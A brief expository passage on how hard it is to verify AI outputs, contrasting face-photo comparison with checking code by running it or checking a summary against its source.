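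A reviewer comparing two photographs of a stranger usually cannot establish from the pictures alone whether they show the same person. Some other AI outputs are easier to verify. A programmer can run code written by an AI system, and an editor can check an AI summary against the original document. But an editor who reads only the summary and finds it plausible loses this advantage, and is likely to miss the most convincing errors.
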